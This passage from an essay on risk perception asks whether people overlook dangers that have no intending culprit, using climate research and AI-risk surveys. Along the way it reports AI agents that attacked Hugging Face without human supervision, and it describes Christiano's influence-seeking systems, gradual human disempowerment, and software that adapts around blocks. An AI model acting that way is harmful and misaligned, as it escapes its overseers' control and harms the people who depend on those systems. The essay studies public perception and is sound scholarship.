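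In Bigman and colleagues' imaginary lawsuit, the company benefited when people saw no bad motive in its algorithm, because the claim depended on intent. Bonta's claim depends on what OpenAI knew and failed to do, so the more wilful its models look, the worse the company looks. Participants who had to divide 100% between an AI and its maker couldn't have assigned more blame to both.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman said the company had worked to address "misaligned model activity" and strengthened its safeguards. Headlines also mentioned both the agents and their maker. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) put "rogue" in quotation marks and reported Bonta's view that a lack of safeguards led to the attack.

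The suit is poor evidence of whom the public blames, though, because Bonta couldn't have sued the agents even if voters blamed them.

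## Do threats without a culprit cause less alarm?

Climate change has no single culprit like the company California could sue, because billions of people each contribute a little to it and hardly any of them want it to happen. If people react less strongly to a danger that nobody intends, they may also worry too little about AI systems that do harm without seeming to want anything.

The best-known argument that threats without a culprit cause less alarm is a July 2006 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. The article proposed this hypothesis but didn't test it. Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a post from Gilbert's blog, reprints the article and explains that an editor had asked him why people weren't "freaking out" about global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore said. Gilbert couldn't recall having thought about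 the question before, but answers came to him quickly.

He proposed that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and climate change lacks. KSJD's *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, a radio interview from 2019, gives each a name beginning with "I":

- Intentional: people constantly think about what others want and plan, and global warming isn't anyone's plan.
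- Immoral: people act when something insults or disgusts them, but no society has a moral rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere.
- Imminent: people duck at once when a ball flies at them, but find it hard to get excited about harm that is decades away.
- Instantaneous: people accept slow changes, such as worsening traffic, that they would never accept overnight.

Terrorism and climate change differ in all four ways, so comparing them can't show which feature matters. Gilbert also compared anthrax, which killed almost nobody, with influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people a year. He thought people worried more about anthrax because someone had sent it deliberately. But anthrax in the post was also much less familiar than flu, which could explain the extra worry.

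### The same loss, on purpose or by accident

To isolate the effect of intention, researchers have to keep the harm the same and change only the reason for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes three such experiments by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske. The first had 80 participants, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. They read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Those who read that he had done it deliberately to make them work harder thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families than other participants did, although the sum was the same.

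That isn't necessarily a mistake, since losing money to a scheming boss may well hurt more. The other two experiments are harder to explain away. Participants read about a town with a water shortage, watched a series of costs flash on a screen, such as $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. Those who thought a drought had caused the shortage were right to within about $100. Those who thought a man had diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200, even when they could earn money by being accurate, and even when they could separately enter the damages he should pay as punishment.

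Ames and Fiske warn in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015) that society may therefore spend more on intended harms than on worse harms that nobody intended. This would support Gilbert's argument, but the participants in their study were adding up damage that had already happened, and might have exaggerated it without being any more afraid of a future water shortage.

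Intention has a much larger effect on blame than on fear. In *Moral contamination*, people judged someone who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. Blame ratings averaged 6.6 if the person meant to do it and 0.9 if not, a difference of five standard deviations. We shouldn't expect fear to depend on intention nearly as much, because a child is just as likely to break an arm in a playground full of careless people.

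Terrorism is the usual example of fear out of proportion to the danger. *Putting Terror in Its Place* cites a poll in which about 45% of Americans were worried that terrorists would harm them or someone in their family. Terrorists killed 2,889 Americans in the United States on 11 September 2001, but only 240 in the following 17 years.

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gerd Gigerenzer explains the fear of flying after the September 11 attacks without mentioning intention. He argues that people dread unlikely events that kill many people at once. Some Americans drove instead of flying, and he estimates that the extra road deaths in the three months after the attacks outnumbered the passengers killed on the four planes. An accidental crash can also kill hundreds of people at once, so by his account it should cause much the same dread.

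Americans' stated priorities partly fit both accounts. In a national survey, people valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. But they valued preventing a traffic death about as highly as preventing a terrorism death, though very few traffic deaths are intentional.

A simulation offers only limited evidence that threats without a culprit cause less alarm. Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, modelled how a city of a million adults would react if 500 people died at a theme park from an exploding propane tank, a bomb or a release of anthrax. In the model, the two attacks led to intense news coverage and widespread fear, which rose quickly and faded slowly. But the researchers had already scored each event for how much it seemed to warn of future danger, giving the accident 0.3, the bomb 0.8 and the anthrax 1. They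 based these scores on a survey and on conversations with emergency workers, so the result partly repeats what went into the model. The attacks' higher scores also make sense without any special sensitivity to intention, because an attacker may strike again.

### Human causes without human intentions

A harm can have a human cause even if nobody intended it. In four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014, *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*) found that people judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds an oil spill killed, as worse when people had caused it than when nature had. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's argument, because people cause climate change, so by this evidence it should upset them more than the same warming from natural causes would.

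The participants may also have been reacting to nature's good reputation rather than to whether there was a culprit. Siegrist and Sütterlin found that people given identical information about risk judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power, though engineers build both. People's feelings about the hazard influenced how they interpreted the information. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* also suggests that people with a romantic view of nature may be lenient towards its dangers.

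A human cause can change what people do as well as what they think. In an experiment by Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, 3,031 people played a game in pairs for money. A safe choice paid a fixed sum. A risky choice paid more if the partner played safe, but if both players took the risk, neither got anything. There was also an urn, and if a red ball came out of it, which had a 40% chance, both players got nothing whatever they had chosen. About 40% of players took the risk, so anyone who took it could lose in three ways:

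only because the partner also took the risk: 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

only because of a red ball: 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

for both reasons: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

The players knew the odds and had a new partner in the second round, so learning why they had lost the first round gave them no useful information about the second. Yet 45% of the risk-takers who learned that the players' choices had caused their loss switched to the safe choice, compared with 24% of those who learned that the ball had caused it. When the researchers didn't reveal the cause, about a third switched, whether it was the players' choices or the ball.

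This is good evidence that people treat human causes differently even when they have no practical reason to. But nobody in the game wanted anyone else to lose, and the players who switched had helped cause the loss themselves. They may have felt regret or guilt rather than fear of an enemy.

Having someone else to blame can even make people do less. In *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation*, Shreedhar and Mourato (2020) gave 1,081 people in Britain different accounts of how the pandemic began. One said the virus probably came from wild animals at a market. A second added that human destruction of nature makes such infections more likely. A third also mentioned Donald Trump's suggestion that the virus came from a laboratory.

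People who read the second account supported conservation policies more than a control group did, especially a ban on the commercial wildlife trade. Adding the laboratory weakened this effect. No account changed the average donation to a conservation charity or what people said they would do themselves.

A culprit may make people angrier without making them more helpful. Shreedhar and Mourato write that human causes make people more outraged, and so more willing to pay to repair the damage, but that people are less willing to pay when they think someone else, such as a polluting company, should. *Belief in a Just What?* cites research in which people showed more altruism and community support after disasters they attributed to nature than after those they attributed to other people.

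### A weak moral trigger

In 2012, Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff published a fuller account of why climate change doesn't feel like a moral emergency. They argued that moral judgement depends heavily on quick intuitions, which climate change fails to trigger for six reasons. It is abstract and complicated. Nobody means to cause it. People who feel accused of causing it defend themselves by playing it down. Uncertainty about its effects leaves room for wishful thinking. Political groups disagree about which moral values matter, and campaigners often appeal only to the values of one side. The victims seem far away in space and time.

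The lack of intention is only one of these reasons. The reasons involving politics and self-defence have the advantage of predicting differences between people. Someone who drives to work and votes for a party that opposes climate policy has more reason to play down climate change than someone who does neither.

The self-defence explanation seems to conflict with the game, where people who learned that they had contributed to a loss were more likely to change their behaviour. But they could do so with one click, and no political party had told them that the risky choice was part of their way of life.

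### Plenty of concern

International surveys mostly contradict the starting claim of Gilbert's article, that people don't care much about global warming. Our World in Data describes a 2024 study by Andre and colleagues in which 69% of people across 125 countries said they would give 1% of their income to tackle climate change. On average, people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would say the same. In the same survey, 89% wanted their government to do more. A later United Nations survey in 77 countries found that 80% wanted stronger action from their governments.

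Americans who told an interviewer they would give money gave 43% more to a climate charity in a separate test than those who said they would not, so the answers are informative even though such promises are easy to make. But people can support climate policy without being nearly as alarmed as they would be by a man with a stick. Gilbert could therefore be wrong that threats without a culprit cause less concern, but still right that they cause less alarm.

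The share of people willing to give 1% ranged from 30% to 93% across countries. It averaged 64% in the coldest fifth of countries and 77% in the hottest. This fits Gilbert's point that people respond to dangers that have already arrived. It doesn't support his point about intention, because climate change lacks intent in hot and cold countries alike, and a bias that everyone shares can't explain why countries differ.

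*Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant*, a blog post written soon after Gilbert's article, makes a similar objection. It says environmentalists saw definite faces behind climate change, including those of George W. Bush and oil company executives. People can therefore disagree about whether a danger has a culprit. Some even blame companies for earthquake damage. In *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, people from a community damaged by an earthquake rated the causes of the damage and who was to blame, on a scale from 0 to 9. They rated nature well above building firms as a cause (7.5 against 4.6), but blamed the two about equally (5.5 for nature and 5.6 for the firms). They had some reason to blame the firms, because badly built houses are more likely to collapse.

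COVID-19 is the clearest case of alarm about something with no intentions. By April 2020, governments had told about half the world's population to stay at home. *Connectedness With Nature and Individual Responses to a Pandemic* found that people asked early in the pandemic what the virus brought to mind most often mentioned basic facts about it, precautions such as masks, and death. People didn't need a culprit to be frightened, though some did look for one, as the laboratory story shows.

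The virus was imminent and spread fast, so the reaction to it is compatible with the rest of Gilbert's theory and shows only that people can be alarmed without seeing an intention. Reactions also split by party, at least in the United States, where Democrats soon worried much more than Republicans did.

### Why action is slow

If most people want more done about climate change, other reasons must explain why governments have done so little. The usual explanations make different predictions.

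| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from climate change |
|---|---|---|
| No culprit | Low concern almost everywhere | Most people in most countries express concern |
| Delay | More concern where the effects have arrived | People in hotter countries are more willing to pay |
| Cost | Less willingness where cutting emissions means giving up more | 62% would give 1% in the richest fifth of countries, 78% in the poorest |
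| Distrust of government | Little demand for government action | 89% want their government to do more |
| Partisanship | Opposite reactions to the same message | Green labels can put sceptics off |
| Collective action | People hold back if they expect others to | People who expect more support from others are more willing to pay |

The evidence on partisanship comes from research that Chapman and Lickel (2016) describe. The words "Protect the Environment" made people who were likely to doubt climate change less inclined to buy a product, which the lack of a culprit wouldn't explain.

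Collective action looks like the best of these explanations for the gap between what people want done and what they do. For each extra percentage point of support people expected from others, their own willingness to pay was 0.46 points higher. They underestimated that support by 26 points, so correcting the mistake might raise willingness to pay considerably. But the causation may run the other way, since people who would pay may assume that others would too. Distrust is harder to rule out than it appears from the table, because people can demand that a government act and still doubt that it will spend their money well.

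These explanations all concern the public, but the cause may lie elsewhere. *Underestimating the crowd* (2024), published in The Lancet Planetary Health, lists powerful people's desire to keep things as they are among the possible reasons for slow progress. If those people are the main obstacle, a more frightened public would help only by putting more pressure on them.

### From the climate to AI

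Some AI systems resemble climate change in the ways Gilbert described, though the comparison is poor in other ways. A feed that keeps millions of people up slightly too late harms each of them a little, gradually and without malice. Two pricing programs that overcharge drivers by a few pence do the same.

| | Climate change | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Billions of people, though a few companies sell much of the fuel | A small number of well-known companies |
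| Villains in fiction | Rarely the weather itself | HAL 9000, the Terminator and many others |
| Incidents | Floods and fires, which might have happened anyway | Some with a clear cause, such as the attack on Hugging Face |
| Reaction to countermeasures | None | Some systems adapt |

If Gilbert is right about intention, the first three differences should make AI more alarming than climate change. He said global warming lacked an evildoer, but fiction has already given AI one, and people can hold companies responsible even when a system has no bad motive. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, people also blame those who should have foreseen a harm, even if they didn't.

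That blame may have little practical effect. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that in the month after BP's oil spill in 2010, sales at its petrol stations fell by 4.2% and their margins by 2.9 cents a gallon. BP's earlier green advertising significantly softened the effect on prices. An AI company with a friendly public image might get similar protection.

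The last difference matters most for the kind of system that people may fail to notice, because such a system may adapt to attempts to stop it. A feed that pursues watch time, for example, may find a way around whatever a viewer blocks. Although oil companies respond to climate policy, the atmosphere doesn't, and a sea wall that is high enough for a given tide will hold back that tide every time.

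Antibiotic resistance is a closer comparison than climate change. Bacteria have no face, and they adapt to what doctors do through natural selection, without any plan. Climate surveys can't show how people react to a mindless threat that adapts, but researchers could test this by describing the same infection either as unchanging or as becoming resistant to each new drug, then asking people how worried they are and what they would do about it.

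## Do missing cues change which AI risks people worry about?

Research on the climate can't settle whether people overlook dangerous AI systems because those systems have no face or body. But the claim makes predictions about AI that researchers can test. If people worry more about things they recognise as agents, and recognise agents mainly by animate cues, then:

- They should worry less about a program running in the background than about a robot or chatbot that could do equal damage.
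- They should worry less about gradually losing control to many systems than about a single hostile machine.
- They should worry more about a system once they can see it pursuing a goal.

The condition of equal damage matters, because people might fear an armed robot more than a video feed simply because the robot can shoot them. Opinion surveys rarely hold the danger constant, and very few vary the cues, so most provide only weak evidence about these predictions.

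### Background systems, robots and chatbots

The largest recent survey that bears on background systems is *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025. After reading a description of AI whose examples were self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces and apps that recommend music, 48.6% chose one of the top two ratings for the risk to society. When the question was about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, 40.3% did.

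This looks like the opposite of the prediction, since recommendation apps work in the background and ChatGPT holds conversations. However, the first description also mentioned military uses and replacing human workers. The top two answers for AI in general were "mostly risky" and "very risky", while those for generative AI were "very risky" and "extremely risky", so a respondent had to be more worried to count towards the second figure.

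Eom and colleagues also conclude that Americans see limited agency in generative AI, but most of their questions were about trust. Only 22.3% agreed that these systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, but people could disagree because they think the systems act on their own and make bad decisions. The statement closest to agency was that the systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", which 41.5% agreed with and 33.3% disagreed with. About 65% thought the systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which seems hard to square with seeing little agency in them. Eom and colleagues don't compare people who saw more agency with those who saw less, so their figures can't show whether people who see more agency in AI worry about it more.

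*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's survey of 402 US residents. Most disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Half the participants had talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. If conversation makes people see an agent and worry about it, that half should have been more worried than the rest, but Hedrih gives results only for the whole group. The answers date from June 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots.

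Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, varied something closer to a cue, the wording used to describe AI. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Some people read versions that described the systems in human terms, while others read plain versions. For example, one passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including one about whether humans might lose control of AI. The wording made little or no difference to how their views changed.

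This is good evidence that a few pages of human-like language don't frighten people. It doesn't show whether people fear recommenders less than chatbots, because the questions about control were about AI in general. To find out, researchers would need to describe the same system to all participants and vary only the form it takes. For example, they could describe a program that decides which districts lose power in a shortage, and tell some participants that it is a robot in the control room, others that it is a chatbot, and others that it runs unseen on a server.

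### Catastrophes without a villain

Several researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe without any single machine turning on its makers. People who worry only about hostile machines will miss these dangers.

Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly, as Paul Christiano (2019) notes in *What failure looks like*. A program can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn in the same way to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can easily measure whether it has helped. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals. A police force that uses AI to lower reported crime might end up with a system that suppresses complaints.

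At first, people can notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct without using more systems trained by trial and error, which pursue easily measured goals of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

The second half of Christiano's essay does describe something like a villain. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and they would score well because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. They would seem harmless until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from many of them failing at once.

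In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that its phrasing misleads readers into thinking that these scenarios involve no robot armies. He cited a Vox article that presented the first scenario as one of human irrelevance rather than extinction. This is only one anecdote, but if he is right, a journalist underestimated a danger because the description had no obvious attacker, as the under-detection claim would predict.

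In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a risk that involves no villain. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy products. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps humans in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so political remedies weaken along with economic ones. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say, and economic growth hides the change.

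Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice this and stop it, but most of their answer explains why it would be hard to stop. A company's managers might see exactly what was happening and still replace staff with AI because their competitors had. The paper's argument could therefore be right even if people are good at noticing agents.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single overwhelming event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat these smaller harms as ethical or social risks rather than threats to humanity's survival. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technological progress will continue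 without interruption, though this assumption has held so far.

### Ranking the worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, or read none. In the last experiment, with 4,800 Americans, people thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than present harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely within ten years. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently lower concern about present harms.

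Neither kind of headline was specifically about gradual loss of control, so the experiments can't show whether people worry less about that than about a hostile machine. But if Kasirzadeh is right, people who worry about misinformation and lost jobs are worrying about problems that could contribute to a catastrophe, even if they don't expect one.

A survey for the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, allows a more direct comparison. In October 2025, 403 American adults rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The table shows seven of these concerns, ranked by average rating.

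| Rank | Concern | What the definition described |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | Fake content and bots that pretend to be people |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | AI used to deceive individuals |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes and other powerful bodies using AI for surveillance |
| 6 | "Slaughterbots" | Weapons that find and kill targets by themselves |
| 7 | Ceding control | Automated systems taking over more and more of society |
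| 13 | Superintelligence | An AI far beyond human ability that gains power over civilisation |
| 16 | AI suffering | AI systems that feel pain, for instance when people use them |

Gradual loss of control ranked above a single superintelligent machine, the opposite of what under-detection predicts. The evidence is weak because the averages in the middle of the list were close together, so their order is uncertain. The definitions also weren't equivalent, since participants read that superintelligence was a "hypothetical scenario" but saw no such warning in the definition of gradual loss of control.

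The top three concerns are mostly about what people do with AI. This fits Gilbert's argument that intentional threats alarm people most, but people could also rank these harms first just because they are already happening.

One survey result hints that agency does matter. People who called themselves more spiritual were more worried about slaughterbots, superintelligence, relationships with AI and AI suffering, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.25. All four involve a machine that resembles an agent. Spirituality had no comparable link with ceding control or any of the other 11 concerns. Perhaps people who readily see minds in things worry more about machines that seem to have one. However, Travis M. reported only correlations above 0.15, so those for the other concerns may have been just below that, and the survey wasn't designed to test this idea.

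A ranking of worries can also hide the effect of a missing villain, because worry depends on how likely people think something is. As a rough model:

worry = chance that it happens × how alarming it would be

Suppose someone finds a hostile machine five times as alarming as gradual loss of control, because gradual loss has no villain. She thinks the machine has a 2% chance of appearing and gradual loss has a 20% chance. If her worry is probability multiplied by alarm, she worries twice as much about gradual loss (0.20 × 1 = 0.20) as about the machine (0.02 × 5 = 0.10).

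Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the outcome the same for everyone. They might ask people to suppose that by 2050 humans can no longer overrule AI systems, and tell half of them that one machine seized control and the other half that thousands of programs each took over a few decisions. Both groups would read that their scenario was equally likely, then say how much they would give up to prevent it.

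### When people can see the goal

If people miss some dangers because they can't see a system's goal, showing them the goal should make them more worried. This fits Pauketat and Manoli's finding that people feel more threatened by autonomy in an AI than by sentience. However, an AI that acts on its own may be more dangerous whether or not it has a goal.

In the Clearer Thinking survey, about half the participants also read longer descriptions of each concern. Their average worry was only 0.14 points higher than the other participants' on the scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. But few of the descriptions explained how a system pursues a goal. The one on superintelligence said that an AI told to make as much money as possible would also try to stop anyone from interfering. The reported comparison averages all 16 concerns, so it could miss an effect on worry about superintelligence.

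Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles that warned of catastrophe, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. The articles changed people's views substantially, and the readers also described a chatbot in more human terms than before. They may have picked up the articles' language, but fear may also make people see more agency in AI. If so, finding that worried people see more agency in AI wouldn't show that they saw it before they became worried.

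Surveys over time are even harder to interpret, because chatbots made AI's mistakes more familiar and may also have made its abilities more visible. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that, except in hiring, far fewer people after the boom wanted AI to make decisions with humans stepping in only when needed.

The July attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners a real case of AI agents pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which liberals and conservatives used dials to react to messages about AI risk. In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the August round, the script described the attack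 instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

The result fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence. Engagious names no client and gives no sample size or figures for the effect. The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Most importantly, the attack really happened, so it may have persuaded people because it was real rather than because it revealed a goal. In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for such policies.

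Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about AI move people when they are concrete. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say they aim to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

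This method measures only relative preference. Someone who found all four messages alarming still had to call one the least compelling, so extinction could come last and still worry people. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also sharply lower the average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. The test didn't vary agency either, since a message about jobs can be concrete without showing that any system has a goal.

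Researchers could test whether concreteness or visible goal-seeking better explains which AI risks worry people by comparing two equally concrete stories. In both, software breaks into a hospital's computers and does the same damage. In one, it blindly copies itself, and in the other, it changes its route each time the staff block it. If the second story worried people more, visible goal-seeking would be the better explanation.

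### Too many agents in the literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the opposite complaint, that discussions of AI catastrophe attribute too much agency to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many describe AI in human terms. One predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Almost all treat AI as a standalone agent and ignore the companies, chips and investment it depends on. In an interview quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar similarly warned that superintelligence isn't the greatest risk just because it is easy to talk about.

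The criticism is fair for papers that assume machines will become conscious, since an optimizer can be dangerous without being conscious. But Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and excluded blogs and books, although they say these dominate the debate. Their sample therefore leaves out Christiano's essay, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote after the search. Both accounts pay close attention to companies and governments.

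Bareis and colleagues also class autonomy, along with consciousness and sentience, as a speculative property. But autonomy can mean just acting without supervision, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A writer who calls an AI system autonomous in this sense is describing its behaviour and needn't imagine that it has a mind.

### Choosing the words

Calling a system an agent is useful because the word suggests that the system persists and adapts. A viewer who thinks of her feed as an agent is more likely to expect it to adapt when she blocks something.

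The same word can mislead her about motives, because she may imagine that the feed dislikes her or wants to be free. It can also obscure who is responsible. Freire and colleagues warn that phrases such as "the AI decided" draw attention away from the people who designed and deployed a system. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose objectives depend on human design and use. The term reminds people that the system has makers, but "tool" might suggest something that does nothing until a person uses it, which is wrong for a background agent.

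The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that human-like language may do only a little good or harm, at least after one reading. The human-like articles described recommender systems as "smart engines" that influenced what people bought, while the plain ones described companies using algorithms to influence them. The wording made little or no difference to how people ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI. Hou and colleagues caution that years of such language might have more effect than an hour of it.

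Their articles changed only the vocabulary. A writer can also state the facts that the word "agent" merely suggests, for example by telling the viewer: "The company trained this feed to keep people watching. If you block one kind of video, it will show you whatever else is likely to keep you here." The viewer then knows who is responsible and what to expect, and the writer doesn't have to decide whether the feed is an agent.
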